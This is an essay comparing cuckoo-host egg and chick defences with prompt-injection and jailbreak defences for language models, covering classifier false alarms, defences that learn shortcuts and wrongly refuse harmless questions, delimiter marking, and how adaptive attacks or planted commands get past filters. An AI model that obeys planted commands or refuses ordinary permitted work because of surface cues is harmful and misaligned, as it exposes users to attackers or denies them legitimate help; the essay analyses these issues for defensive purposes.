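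Experience can make a host stricter about which eggs it accepts. Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023), in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, tested this on American robins, whose nests brown-headed cowbirds parasitise. They first gave each nest either a speckled model egg like a cowbird's or a blue one like a robin's. A day later they removed the egg if it was still there and added a deep blue egg, which robins reject about half the time. Robins that had received the cowbird-like egg rejected the deep blue one in 18 of 23 nests, compared with 9 of 20 nests given the robin-like egg. Because the deep blue egg looked nothing like a cowbird's, the robins had become more suspicious of unusual eggs in general, at least for a day, rather than just learning to recognise one kind of fake.

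Xu and colleagues then modelled how such learning would affect the evolution of both hosts and cowbirds. Each simulated host lays two clutches. It compares the largest egg in the nest with the second largest, and is more likely to throw out the largest if it is much larger. After throwing out an egg, the host becomes stricter with its second clutch, even if the egg was its own. When hosts learned more from experience, they also evolved stricter inborn thresholds. If few nests contained cowbird eggs, more learning by hosts also led cowbirds to evolve eggs that matched the hosts' more closely.

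When learning was very strong, the cowbirds' eggs became smaller than the hosts'. The largest egg in a nest was then usually the host's own, and strict hosts threw out so many of their own eggs that selection began to favour more tolerant hosts. This reversal depends on the model's rule that hosts reject only eggs that are too large, whereas real hosts might start rejecting eggs that are too small. Still, the model shows how a defence can harm the defender when the fakes change and the rule for rejecting them stays the same.

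Learning can also go wrong at the start, if the first example is a fake. *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* (Lotem, 1993) uses a model to explain why birds that learn to recognise their eggs do not learn to recognise their chicks. A first-time parent with a cuckoo egg in its nest still sees mostly its own eggs, but a cuckoo chick soon has the nest to itself, so a parent that learned from it would later reject its own young.

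A simplified calculation shows how severe this problem is. Suppose cuckoos take over a share q of broods, and count a brood without a cuckoo as worth 1. A parent that never rejects chicks gets 1 − q on average from each later brood. A parent that learned from its own chicks would reject a later cuckoo chick and might have time to nest again, which is worth r. Each later brood is then worth (1 − q) + qr. But only a share 1 − q of parents learn from their own chicks, and the rest get nothing from later broods. The average for parents that learn is

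(1 − q) · [(1 − q) + qr]

This is greater than 1 − q only if r is greater than 1, meaning that getting rid of a cuckoo chick and starting again would have to be worth more than never having had a cuckoo. Learning is therefore worse than not learning at any level of parasitism. The calculation assumes that a parent learns once, from its first brood, and has no other information. Lotem notes that hosts discriminate between chicks mostly where the parasite grows up alongside the host's young, so that a parent can see both.

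Security software that learns what normal activity looks like faces the same risk if attackers are already active while it is learning.

### Filters for rare attacks

Developers often protect a language model with a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads requests or replies and blocks those it judges harmful. The acceptance threshold applies to this classifier too. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifier catches 95% of malicious requests while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are malicious, and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged requests, or 0.94%, are malicious.

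This doesn't make the classifier useless. An alarm is 95 times likelier to come from a malicious request than from a harmless one, so by the formula, blocking is worthwhile if

95 > 9,999 · C / B

which means that letting a malicious request through must cost more than about 105 times as much as refusing a harmless one. A developer might easily accept that ratio for requests about making a biological weapon, but not for requests to write something rude. For half of the alarms to be real, the classifier would have to flag fewer than one harmless request in 10,000.

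The classifier also has to catch 95% of the attacks that people actually send, and adaptive attacks usually got past the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested. If the classifier caught only 10% of malicious requests and still refused harmless ones just as often, blocking would be worthwhile only if a missed attack did about 1,000 times as much harm as a false refusal.

A defender who finds a better cue can accept fewer fakes and also reject fewer genuine items. In *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared four African hosts of a parasitic finch by swapping eggs between nests of the same species. Zitting cisticolas, whose eggs come in a few clearly distinct types, accepted 40% of foreign eggs, compared with about half for the other three species. They also threw out the fewest of their own eggs, doing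 so only once in 90 trials. Similarly, a model's developers would gain more from a classifier based on what a request would do than from adjusting the threshold of one based on how the request is worded.

### Shortcuts that defences learn

A developer who trains a model to resist attacks needs examples of attacks. In commonly used collections, the attacks tend to come late in the input, contain stock phrases about ignoring earlier instructions, and concern only a few subjects. The model may learn any of these features as a proxy for malicious intent.

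Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested for three shortcuts of this kind, involving position, trigger words and topic. Every test input was harmless, so every refusal was a mistake. They tested versions of two small open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, with and without one of two defences against prompt injection. StruQ puts instructions and outside data in separately marked fields and trains the model to prioritise the instructions. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of desirable and undesirable answers. They also tested five external filters.

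For the position test, they put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and professional knowledge, the models refused to answer at these rates:

| Model | Defence | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
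| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Llama 3 answered 62% of the second questions correctly without a defence and 5% with StruQ. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the defended models refused between 34% and 74% of the second questions. When Li and colleagues gave a StruQ-defended Mistral five questions in a row, it became more likely to refuse each successive question.

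A typical injection adds a second instruction after the first, so a second question has the same form as an attack. The models should judge an instruction by whether the user or an outsider wrote it. In the training data, however, late instructions nearly always came from attackers, and the models seem to have learned to judge by position instead.

The evidence about trigger words is more mixed. Li and colleagues compared refusal rates on about 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts with those on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. Among the external filters, LakeraGuard's rate rose from 9.1% to 58.5% and ProtectAIv2's from 13.8% to 53.9%. Rates for the models with built-in defences rose by at most 16 percentage points, and one model's rate did not rise. Two other filters already rejected about 65% of the ordinary prompts.

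The two sets of prompts may differ in more than the trigger words, so removing those words and retesting the same prompts is more informative. ProtectAIv2's refusals then fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, but LakeraGuard's fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%. Trigger words therefore account for much of ProtectAIv2's problem, but LakeraGuard must have been reacting mainly to something else in the prompts.

The third shortcut, a tendency to do worse on subjects absent from the defence's training data, has the weakest support. Li and colleagues report that average accuracy on three sets of exam questions fell from 31.6% to 12.8% in Llama 3 with StruQ, and from 23.3% to 10.1% in Mistral with SecAlign, but they did not compare familiar with unfamiliar subjects. For three of the four defended models, the averages also match those from the two-question test, so they probably include the effect of position. Accuracy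 on the first questions gives a better idea of the general loss. On MMLU, the defences lowered it from 68% to 60% or 55% in Llama 3, and from 45.5% to about 30% in Mistral.

A defence that relies on a proxy gives outsiders a second way to attack. Someone could make an agent ignore a competitor's web page, or abandon its task, by adding a few harmless words that the agent's filter associates with attacks. The filter can also miss real attacks that lack those words. Brood parasites may exploit hosts' defences in a similar way. Ruiz-Raya and Soler discuss evidence that a parasite's egg in a young bird's first clutch can become part of the bird's template for its own eggs, so that the bird accepts such eggs later.

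### Agents on long tasks

False alarms matter more for agents, because a long task gives a filter many chances to make one. If a filter wrongly stops 1% of steps, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 39% of tasks with 50 steps. With an error rate of 0.05%, it would interrupt about 2.5%.

Errors caused by a shortcut are not independent, because an agent that refuses in response to some feature of the task will probably refuse again when the software prompts a retry. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) measured the effect on 97 harmless tasks, such as banking and travel planning, in which an agent could take up to ten steps. They added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs.

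| Model | Defence | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

Many defended agents failed at the first step, before receiving any tool output that could contain an attack. With SecAlign, they usually refused to use the tools, and with StruQ, they usually produced commands that the software could not read. The defences therefore damaged a basic skill as well as making the models too suspicious.

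Retrying helped some agents much more than others. Llama 3 with StruQ got its first action wrong more than three-quarters of the time but still completed 80.4% of the tasks. Mistral with SecAlign got its first action right more often but almost never completed a task. SecAlign doubled the share of tasks on which Mistral ran out of steps, which was already 49.5% without a defence. Li and Zhao emphasise a larger gap, with defended models running out of steps on up to 99% of tasks and undefended ones on 13%, but those figures come from different models.

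Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign from Meta, completed nearly as many tasks as undefended Llama 3. The comparison isn't exact, because Meta SecAlign is built on the slightly newer Llama 3.1, but it still suggests that the heavy losses come from how developers trained particular defences, and that better training can avoid most of them. However, Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search nearly always beat Meta SecAlign.

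### Better data and cheaper classifiers

Developers of deployed systems have reduced these drawbacks considerably. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen both user requests and model replies. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples, which a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In 2025 the company reported that the classifiers reduced the success rate of a large set of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. With them, the model refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computation.

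Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. A check that takes very little computation monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation, and passes only suspicious conversations to a classifier that takes more. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and used a fortieth of the computation needed to run a full classifier on every exchange.

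Adding a second classifier to the invented filter from earlier reduces false alarms. The filter flags about 1% of all requests, and the second classifier reads only those. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it will flag about 90 of the 95 malicious requests that reach it and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. Nearly half of the final alarms are then real, and the system refuses only one harmless request in 10,000. It also misses about five more attacks, because both classifiers must flag an attack to stop it. The benefit shrinks if both classifiers have learned the same shortcut, because a harmless request that contains a suspicious word will then fail both checks.

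Even a refusal rate of 0.05% means about 500 refusals per million requests. If only 100 of the million are malicious, most refusals still affect harmless users. Those users are unlikely to be a random sample, because a filter that reacts to the vocabulary of attacks will mostly inconvenience people who use that vocabulary at work, such as security engineers. In a set of 61 harmless technical texts that Li and Zhao chose because they contain such terms, Llama 3 refused none without a defence and 70.5% with the StruQ defence. An average refusal rate over all traffic would not show that one group is refused this often.

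Better training data could also help. Li and colleagues suggest adding harmless examples that look like attacks, such as prompts with two genuine questions or manuals that use the word "override", so that position and vocabulary no longer predict the label. They leave open how this would affect the detection of real attacks. As in the experiments on role separation, developers would first have to find each shortcut. Shortcuts that cause over-refusal are easier to find than gaps in the defence, because harmless users run into them by accident and complain, while attackers have good reason to keep quiet about the gaps they find.

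## Signatures and diversity: marks an impostor cannot predict

A host that can't judge eggs any more finely can change its own eggs instead. If each female lays eggs with her own colour and pattern, a cuckoo's egg will look wrong in most nests, even to a bird with ordinary eyesight. Biologists call this individual mark a signature. It works only if it varies between individuals, so that an impostor can't predict which version it will meet. It must also stay consistent within each individual, so that the owner recognises her own eggs. Finally, the signature must be hard to copy, and the defender must check it.

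A simple calculation shows how variety and consistency work together. Suppose a host species has n equally common egg types and a cuckoo lays one of them at random, so that its egg fails to match with probability 1 − 1/n. Suppose also that one of the host's own eggs looks like the wrong type with probability e. An egg that doesn't match is then

(1 − 1/n) / e

times likelier to be in the nest as a cuckoo's egg than as an oddity of the host's own. With ten types and an e of 1%, the ratio is 90. In the earlier example of acceptance thresholds, a host with cuckoo eggs in 1% of nests needed a ratio of 24.75 before rejection was worthwhile, so this host should throw the egg out. If e is 5%, the ratio is only 18 and the host should keep it. Raising the number of types to 1,000 makes lucky matches much rarer but lifts the ratio only to about 20, so variety can't make up for eggs that are inconsistent.

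### Varied eggs or sharper judgement

Spottiswoode and Stevens (2011), in *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, compared two defences, egg signatures and finer judgement, in three Zambian warblers. The cuckoo finch, an African brood parasite, lays in the nests of the tawny-flanked prinia and the red-faced cisticola, but doesn't currently use those of the rattling cisticola at the study site. Spottiswoode and Stevens combined ten measurements of colour, brightness and pattern into a single distance between any two eggs. They then swapped eggs between nests of the same species to see how different an egg had to be before the owner rejected it.

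| | Tawny-flanked prinia | Rattling cisticola | Red-faced cisticola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two females' eggs | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.381 |
| Smallest distance that typically led to rejection | 0.467 | 0.374 | 0.283 |
| Average distance from a cuckoo finch's egg | 0.625 | No parasite at the site | 0.471 |
| Predicted rejection of cuckoo finch eggs | 49% | No parasite at the site | 52% |

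The prinia has the most varied eggs but is the least discriminating in rejecting foreign ones, while the red-faced cisticola has the least varied eggs and is the most discriminating. To predict how often each would reject real parasite eggs, Spottiswoode and Stevens paired host and cuckoo finch eggs at random and applied the rejection rules from their experiments. The predicted rejection rates were almost equal. The cisticola's rate is based on only seven cuckoo finch eggs, and both rates may be too low, since prinias in a later field experiment rejected about 60% of real cuckoo finch eggs even when the colours matched closely.

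Both defences have drawbacks. A host with finer judgement is more likely to throw out a slightly unusual egg of its own. Varied eggs may be worse camouflaged or less well protected from the sun. After people introduced village weavers to places without their usual cuckoo, the birds' eggs gradually lost some of their variety and changed in a way consistent with protection from sunlight.

If a signature needs both variety and consistency, heavily parasitised species should have more of each. *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes* (Caves, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 1,942 eggs from 25 species of African warblers and weavers. It separated two ways for eggs to be distinctive. A species can have a wide range of colours and spot sizes, or it can combine these traits unpredictably. If brown eggs always have large spots and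 blue eggs small ones, a parasite has two types to copy, but if colour and spot size vary independently, it has four.

Parasitised species combined traits less predictably than unparasitised ones, but their eggs were no more consistent within a clutch and did not have a wider range of colours and patterns. Among the parasitised species, those with the least predictable combinations had the least consistent clutches. Caves and colleagues suggest that one defence makes the other less necessary. A host whose parasite rarely matches its eggs well gains little from a more uniform clutch.

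The evidence for this trade-off is weak. It comes from a difference between parasitised and unparasitised species that was no longer statistically significant when the analysis corrected for shared ancestry or excluded two unusual species. Caves and colleagues also cite studies of introduced birds whose eggs became less distinctive and less consistent over 100 to 200 years without parasites, which suggests that parasitism had been maintaining both distinctiveness and consistency. Their measurements also complicate the earlier comparison. The red-faced cisticola's eggs look alike to a person, but their few traits combine about as unpredictably as those of a prinia's eggs, so the cisticola may also rely on a signature.

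### Drongos and a nearly perfect forger

A signature should matter most when the parasite is a good mimic. The fork-tailed drongo, an African songbird, lays eggs that range from white to reddish brown and from plain to heavily blotched, and the African cuckoo's eggs span the same range. In *When perfection isn't enough* (2023), Lund, Dixit and colleagues measured eggs of both species. The average background colours of the two species' eggs should be indistinguishable to a drongo. A statistical classifier using colour and pattern identified the species correctly for about two-thirds of the eggs, compared with half expected from guessing. The researchers sometimes missed a cuckoo egg until it hatched.

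The drongos did much better, because they only had to tell whether an egg was one of their own. Lund and colleagues replaced one egg in each of 114 nests with an egg from another drongo, choosing similar eggs where they could to make the task hard. The drongos rejected 76 of the foreign eggs. In six nests they threw out one of their own eggs, and in two of those six they threw out the foreign egg as well. The total difference across several features of the pattern explained their choices better than any single feature did, which makes sense if the feature that reveals a cuckoo's egg varies from nest to nest.

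Using these results, Lund and colleagues simulated 1,000 cuckoo eggs laid in randomly chosen nests and predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of them. When they assumed instead that every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg, but left the birds' judgement unchanged, the predicted rate fell to 35.9%. The exact rates are uncertain because the simulation used only 28 cuckoo eggs and a rejection rule that explained about 30% of the variation in the drongos' behaviour, but the gap is large.

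The 93.7% figure depends on the cuckoo not choosing a nest to suit her egg. If each host independently had a 6.3% chance of accepting a given egg, a group of ten hosts would have about a 50% chance of including at least one that accepted it. A cuckoo that could recognise that host's nest would defeat much of the defence. Cuckoo finches, at least, lay regardless of whether their eggs match the host's.

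African cuckoos remain fairly common despite the effectiveness of the drongos' signatures. Lund and colleagues estimate that a female cuckoo laying 20 eggs a year produces one fledgling every four years. Cuckoos may live long enough to replace themselves at this rate, or immigrants from areas with less discerning drongos may sustain the population at the study site.

### A mark that the owner does not check

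Tawny-flanked prinia eggs have fine, dark scribbles that cuckoo finch eggs lack. They look like an ideal signature, because the parasite hasn't managed to copy them. *Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry* (Dixit, Choi and colleagues, 2023) showed that a statistical classifier could assign about nine in ten eggs to the right species, relying mainly on measurements that capture the scribbles.

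To test whether prinias also use the scribbles, Dixit and colleagues painted five of them on real cuckoo finch eggs and put the eggs in prinia nests. The birds rejected 65% of these eggs, compared with 57% of eggs painted with blotches and 62% of eggs painted with water. Each group had at most 17 eggs, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but there was no sign that scribbles made prinias more likely to accept the eggs. Prinias may be unable to see such thin lines. If so, the cuckoo finch would gain nothing by copying them, and their absence from its eggs would not be evidence that they are hard to copy.

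### The fairy-wren's password

The superb fairy-wren, a small Australian bird, may use a learned signature to recognise its chicks. A female calls to her eggs during the last days of incubation, and one element of the call differs from female to female. Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues reported in 2012 that her chicks' begging calls resemble this element. When the researchers moved eggs between nests, the chicks' calls were most like those of the foster mother, so the chicks had probably learned them in the egg. Parents also responded more strongly to recordings of chicks from their own nest than to recordings of other chicks.

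Such a password would avoid the problem in Lotem's model, where a parent that learns what its chicks are like from its first brood may learn from a cuckoo chick, because the mother supplies the password herself before there is any chick in the nest to mislead her.

It is less clear how well the password works against cuckoos. Colombelli-Négrel and colleagues found very few cuckoos at their site, according to National Geographic's *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks*, and the biologist Naomi Langmore had earlier found that fairy-wrens abandon only 40% of nests with a cuckoo chick. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chicks can adjust their calls after hatching, so they might also approach the right password by trial and error.

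Later work by some of the same researchers supports the claim that embryos learn the call more than the claim that it defends against cuckoos. Kleindorfer, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Nestling Begging Calls Resemble Maternal Vocal Signatures*, recorded 125 females of eight related species and found that mothers' and nestlings' calls shared an element in all eight. In the superb fairy-wren, this element changed embryos' heart rates more than another part of the call did. A change in heart rate shows that an embryo hears a sound, but not that it will later reproduce it. *Vocal learning in animals and humans* describes similar responses in species that don't learn their calls. Kleindorfer and colleagues mention that red-backed fairy-wren parents give more food to chicks that copy the call more accurately. The call may therefore influence how parents divide food among their own young,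 whether or not it evolved to expose cuckoos.

### Marking text for a language model

Software can mark a language model's input with something much harder to guess than the pattern of an egg. For each request, a program can generate a random string, put the same string before and after any outside text as a delimiter, and tell the model to treat everything in between as information, not commands. A string of eight random letters and digits has about 218 trillion possible values, and an old one is useless for the next request. But the model has to check the delimiters, and an attacker doesn't need to guess the string if the model obeys commands that appear between them.

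The usual role markers are reliable, but a model that judges a text's role by its style makes little use of them, just as prinias make little use of the scribbles on their eggs. Models do seem to check style, but outsiders can imitate it.

One response is to make the mark harder to overlook. Hines and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, compared delimiters with two ways of altering the outside text. In the first, the program inserts a special character between all the words, so the mark runs through the whole text. In the second, it converts the text into a code such as base64, a string of letters and digits that the model has to decode. Encoding changes the text's style as well as its label, so the text no longer looks like a message from a user. Hines and colleagues reported that such marking reduced the attack success rate from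 more than 50% to below 2%, though weaker models had trouble reading the encoded text.

Those figures come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat a marking defence, but their result doesn't show which requirement failed. An attacker can either copy a predictable mark or write a command that the model obeys despite the mark. Encoding makes copying harder, but the model still has to recover the meaning of the text, including any command in it.

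StruQ puts instructions and data in separate fields, set off by reserved markers, and tries to teach the model to check which field an instruction is in. The software removes any imitation of the markers from the data, which makes them hard to copy. But a model can learn the wrong check, and the StruQ models seem to have partly learned to distrust instructions that come late in the input instead.

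Developers can also build the mark into the numbers that represent each token. Wang and colleagues did this by leaving a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages. *ASIDE* (Zverev and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rotation to the internal representation of every token of data, so that the same word starts out as a different set of numbers in an instruction and in a web page. Zverev and colleagues found that models fine-tuned with the rotation separated instructions from data better. The mark doesn't have to be secret or vary between copies, because an outsider controls only the words, and no choice of words can reproduce it.

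A model could still ignore this mark if style predicts the role equally well in training. Adding training examples where style and the mark disagree, such as data written in the voice of a user, fixes this because only the mark then identifies the role correctly. The position gap helped much more against some attacks than others, so a mark that outsiders can't forge didn't ensure that the model used it.

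Ordinary software can check a secret exactly, so another approach is to move part of the check outside the model. In *FATH* (2024), a program gives the model a secret tag, with instructions to answer every command it finds but tag only its answer to the user. The program discards any answer without the tag, which an outsider can't guess. But the model still determines which answer gets the tag, so an attacker who gets it to treat a planted command as the user's will get a correctly tagged answer.

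Knowing who wrote a text also isn't enough to decide whether to follow it. A user may ask an agent to install a program by following the instructions on a web page, and an agent that ignored all commands in outside text would fail. Marking doesn't stop most jailbreaks either, because the adversary is the user, so the message carries the genuine mark.

### Millions of identical copies

Drongos benefit from variety across the population as well as from the mark on each egg. Copies of a language model have no such variety, like the imaginary drongos that all lay the average egg. The copies all rely on the same learned cues, so an attacker can search for a weakness in one and use it against all the others.

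An experiment with bacteria tested whether diversity protects a population. Many bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR, which stores short pieces of viral DNA as memories and uses them to recognise and cut matching viruses later. A virus can escape a memory by mutating the matching part of its own DNA. Van Houte and colleagues (2016), in *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system*, exposed populations of bacteria to a virus. Some populations shared a single memory, and others were mixtures of up to 48 strains with different memories. The virus evolved to overcome the uniform populations but died out in the most varied ones, even though each bacterium was no better protected individually.

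In a simplified model, viruses from one infected cell reach 20 others, and a mutant can infect cells from only one of n equally common strains. It therefore infects 20/n new cells on average. With five strains it averages four cells and spreads, but with 40 it averages half a cell and dies out. To keep spreading among 40 strains, it would need several mutations at once, which is much less likely than one.

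Most attacks on language models don't have to spread in this way. A planted web page can stay online until a vulnerable agent reads it, even if other agents ignore it first. The threshold would apply more directly to an injection that made each agent pass the same text on to others. For ordinary attacks, diversity limits how many users one text can harm, but it doesn't make the attack die out.

Against a fixed attack such as the fake software library, diversity prevents every agent from failing at once but leaves the average loss the same. Four of the 26 models that Zscaler tested paid for the licence key. If every agent used the same model, chosen at random from the 26, there would be a 15% chance that all of them paid and an 85% chance that none did. If users were spread evenly across the models, 15% of them would certainly be exposed.

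Diversity can also reduce the average loss if the attacker tailors the attack to one model. At the rates Jain and colleagues found when they replayed successful attacks, if everybody used the same model, an attack on it would succeed against about 67% of users. If users were divided equally among three models, it would succeed against about 30%, because it would seldom work on the other two. The benefit would be smaller for an attack that transfers well between models. Attackers could also search for texts that work on several models or, unlike a cuckoo that lays at random, find out which model a target uses and choose the attack to suit.

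Spreading users across models protects a population, but using several models can make a single organisation less safe. Suppose a company gives Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini access to the same secret, and an attacker can try each of them for 15 rounds. If the outcomes were independent, the success rates in Jain and colleagues' benchmark imply that the attacker would get the secret about 31% of the time, compared with 7.9% if the company used only Opus. The company would do better to require two models to agree before releasing the secret, although this would take more computation and let either model block a legitimate request.

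A developer that runs different models must also test each one, repair its weaknesses and accept that some are less capable or less secure than the best. The developer could instead train several versions of one model from different random starting points, but each full training run is expensive. Versions trained on the same data may also learn the same cues, as the image networks trained by Crawford and colleagues often did. Varying the instructions and filters around a single model is much cheaper, but every copy still has the same learned proxies.

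## Several lines of defence, and limiting the damage

Defenders can use several defences in sequence, each dealing with attacks that got past the one before. A warbler that accepts a cuckoo's egg could still refuse to feed the chick, and an agent that tries to obey a planted command may lack the access to carry it out. Defenders can also limit the damage if every defence fails.

### From the edge of the nest to the chick

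Many hosts learn to recognise adult parasites, often from other birds' reactions. Feeney and colleagues cite evidence that parasites less often target hosts in large colonies or cooperative groups. But attacking a parasite doesn't always keep it out. Mockingbirds mobbed shiny cowbirds during about 80% of laying visits, and the cowbirds endured the blows until they had laid. Mobbing can still reduce the number of eggs a cowbird destroys during its visit.

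Superb fairy-wrens can still defend themselves by deserting the chick after a cuckoo's egg has hatched. According to the University of Cambridge, the female stops feeding the cuckoo and starts building a new nest, and the cuckoo starves. Her main cue is that the chick is alone, since fairy-wrens usually raise three or four together. She doesn't have to learn what her own chicks look like, so she avoids the risk in Lotem's model of learning this from a cuckoo. The cuckoo produces the cue itself by throwing its nestmates out. Fairy-wrens make fewer mistakes by also considering how the chick looks and sounds, and whether there are cuckoos in the area.

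By the time a fairy-wren deserts, her own brood is dead, so she saves only the time she would have spent on the cuckoo. Gerygones, small songbirds of Australia and nearby islands, can save the brood as well. They pull the live cuckoo chick out of the nest, sometimes within hours of its hatching and before it has evicted any eggs or chicks. *Ejecting chick cheats* (Grim, 2011) describes this as an entirely new kind of host defence, because in all earlier reports the hosts had deserted the chick.

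### How one defence can block another

In 2007 Britton, Planqué and Franks proposed that a good defence at one stage can prevent another from evolving, which they called strategy-blocking. Britton (2009), in *Evolution in a host-parasite system*, explains the model. Leaving aside crowding, a host's expected contribution to next year's population is

w = 1 − ν + Rθf + (1 − g)Rφ(1 − f)

Here ν is the host's chance of dying during the year, R is the number of young it would add without parasites or defences, and f is the share of nests that escape parasitism. The defence works in a share 1 − g of parasitised nests. A defending host keeps a fraction θ of its normal output in an unparasitised nest, and a fraction φ in a parasitised nest where the defence works. A host with no defence contributes 1 − ν + Rf, so defending is better when

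(1 − g)φ(1 − f) > (1 − θ)f

The left side is what the defence saves in parasitised nests, and the right side is what it costs in the others.

An invented example shows how blocking works. Suppose a host has cuckoo eggs in 20 of every 100 nests. Rejecting chicks works in half of the nests where a cuckoo hatches, and nesting again then recovers 40% of a normal brood. Mistaken rejections lose 2% of the output of all other nests. If the host accepts every egg, rejecting chicks saves the equivalent of 4 broods (20 × 0.5 × 0.4) and loses 1.6 (80 × 0.02). If the host already rejects 80% of cuckoo eggs, only four cuckoos hatch, so rejecting chicks saves 0.8 broods and loses 1.92. Rejecting chicks is worthwhile here only if cuckoos hatch in more than about 9% of nests. An egg defence therefore blocks a chick defence only if it stops more than about 55% of cuckoo eggs.

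In the full model, the number of cuckoos also changes. A richer habitat supports more hosts and therefore more cuckoos, but only up to the point where the hosts can barely replace themselves. With Britton's figures for reed warblers, rejecting eggs becomes worthwhile before cuckoos reach that limit, but rejecting chicks as well never does. With the figures for fairy-wrens, rejecting chicks keeps egg rejection from becoming worthwhile. Fairy-wrens have a much better chance of raising another brood after deserting a nest, because Australia's breeding season is longer and their eggs hatch sooner. In the model, having both defences may still be worthwhile for hosts that reproduce quickly in a rich habitat.

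One defence might also help another to evolve, which Kilner and Langmore called "strategy facilitation" in 2011. For example, a host that can recognise adult cuckoos may more easily evolve the ability to recognise their eggs or chicks. Feeney and colleagues consider both blocking and facilitation plausible but difficult to demonstrate.

### Hosts that accept eggs but reject chicks

In *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* (2003), Langmore, Hunt and Kilner showed that some hosts rarely reject a cuckoo's egg but do reject its chick. The table compares their results with those for two other hosts.

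| Host and parasite | Foreign eggs rejected | Cuckoo chicks rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Superb fairy-wren, Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo | 10.6% of model eggs | 40% |
| Superb fairy-wren, shining bronze-cuckoo | 10.6% of model eggs | 100% |
| Fan-tailed gerygone, shining bronze-cuckoo | None | 15 out of 15 |
| Reed warbler, common cuckoo | 19% of real cuckoo eggs | Few |

The fairy-wrens never deserted broods of their own. Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo specialises in fairy-wrens, whereas the shining bronze-cuckoo uses them only occasionally. Langmore and colleagues suggest that rejection by hosts has favoured bronze-cuckoo chicks that resemble the hosts' own, which would explain why the specialist's chicks survive more often. They also argue that hosts came under pressure to reject chicks because cuckoos had got past their egg defences.

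The gerygone figures come from a study in New Caledonia, *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* (Attisano, Sato and colleagues, 2018), which found cuckoo eggs in 30 of 190 nests. The parents accepted every egg but removed all 15 cuckoo chicks that hatched, each within 24 hours. With so few chicks, the true rejection rate could be as low as about 82%.

It is unclear how the gerygones recognise the cuckoo chicks. Their own chicks are either pale or dark, sometimes in the same nest, and all the cuckoo chicks at the sites were pale. Attisano and colleagues estimated how the chicks' colours look to a bird and found that pale and dark gerygone chicks differ more from each other than cuckoo chicks do from pale gerygone chicks. A parent that judged by appearance alone should sometimes throw out its own young, but none did. Gerygones may therefore use a second cue,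 such as smell or sound, though begging calls usually don't have a definite structure until a chick is three or four days old.

Strategy-blocking fits these cases, but so do other explanations. Fairy-wrens and gerygones build domed nests, and *Thicker eggshells are not predicted by host egg ejection behaviour* notes that foreign eggs are hard to see in the dark interior. Chick rejection may therefore have evolved because these hosts could not detect foreign eggs, rather than having removed the need to reject them. Keeping a cuckoo egg may also help a host, because a second cuckoo visiting the nest may remove that egg instead of one of the host's.

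Reed warblers are a difficult case for strategy-blocking. At the fenland sites they accepted most real cuckoo eggs, so their egg defence can't explain why cuckoo chicks are rare there. The low rate of parasitism is a better explanation. Britton also wrote that no known host rejects both eggs and chicks, but Feeney and colleagues cite an experiment by Grim in which reed warblers abandoned chicks that took unusually long to leave the nest. That defence comes very late, but it shows that an imperfect egg defence and a chick defence can exist in the same species.

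### The same stages in a language-model system

The operator of a language model can also intervene at several points between an attack's arrival and the harm it does.

| Stage | Bird host | Language-model system |
|---|---|---|
| Before entry | Drive off the adult parasite | Screen requests, web pages and files before the model reads them |
| After entry | Reject the egg | Train the model to refuse harmful requests and ignore planted commands |
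| Before the main harm | Remove the chick before it evicts the brood | Check the reply or proposed action before it takes effect |
| After all of these fail | Keep some young alive despite the parasite | Limit the data, money and tools within the agent's reach |

Timing matters as much for software as it does for the birds. Checking an agent's command before the software runs it can prevent a payment, but checking the log afterwards can only stop the next one. Similarly, a gerygone saves its current brood, while a fairy-wren that deserts her nest saves only her next breeding attempt.

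Information from an early stage can also make later stages stricter, as when reed warblers that have seen a cuckoo reject more eggs. An operator could let an agent send email freely until it has read a page from an unknown website, then require approval for every message after that. To apply this rule, the operator only needs to record where the agent's information came from, not recognise an attack.

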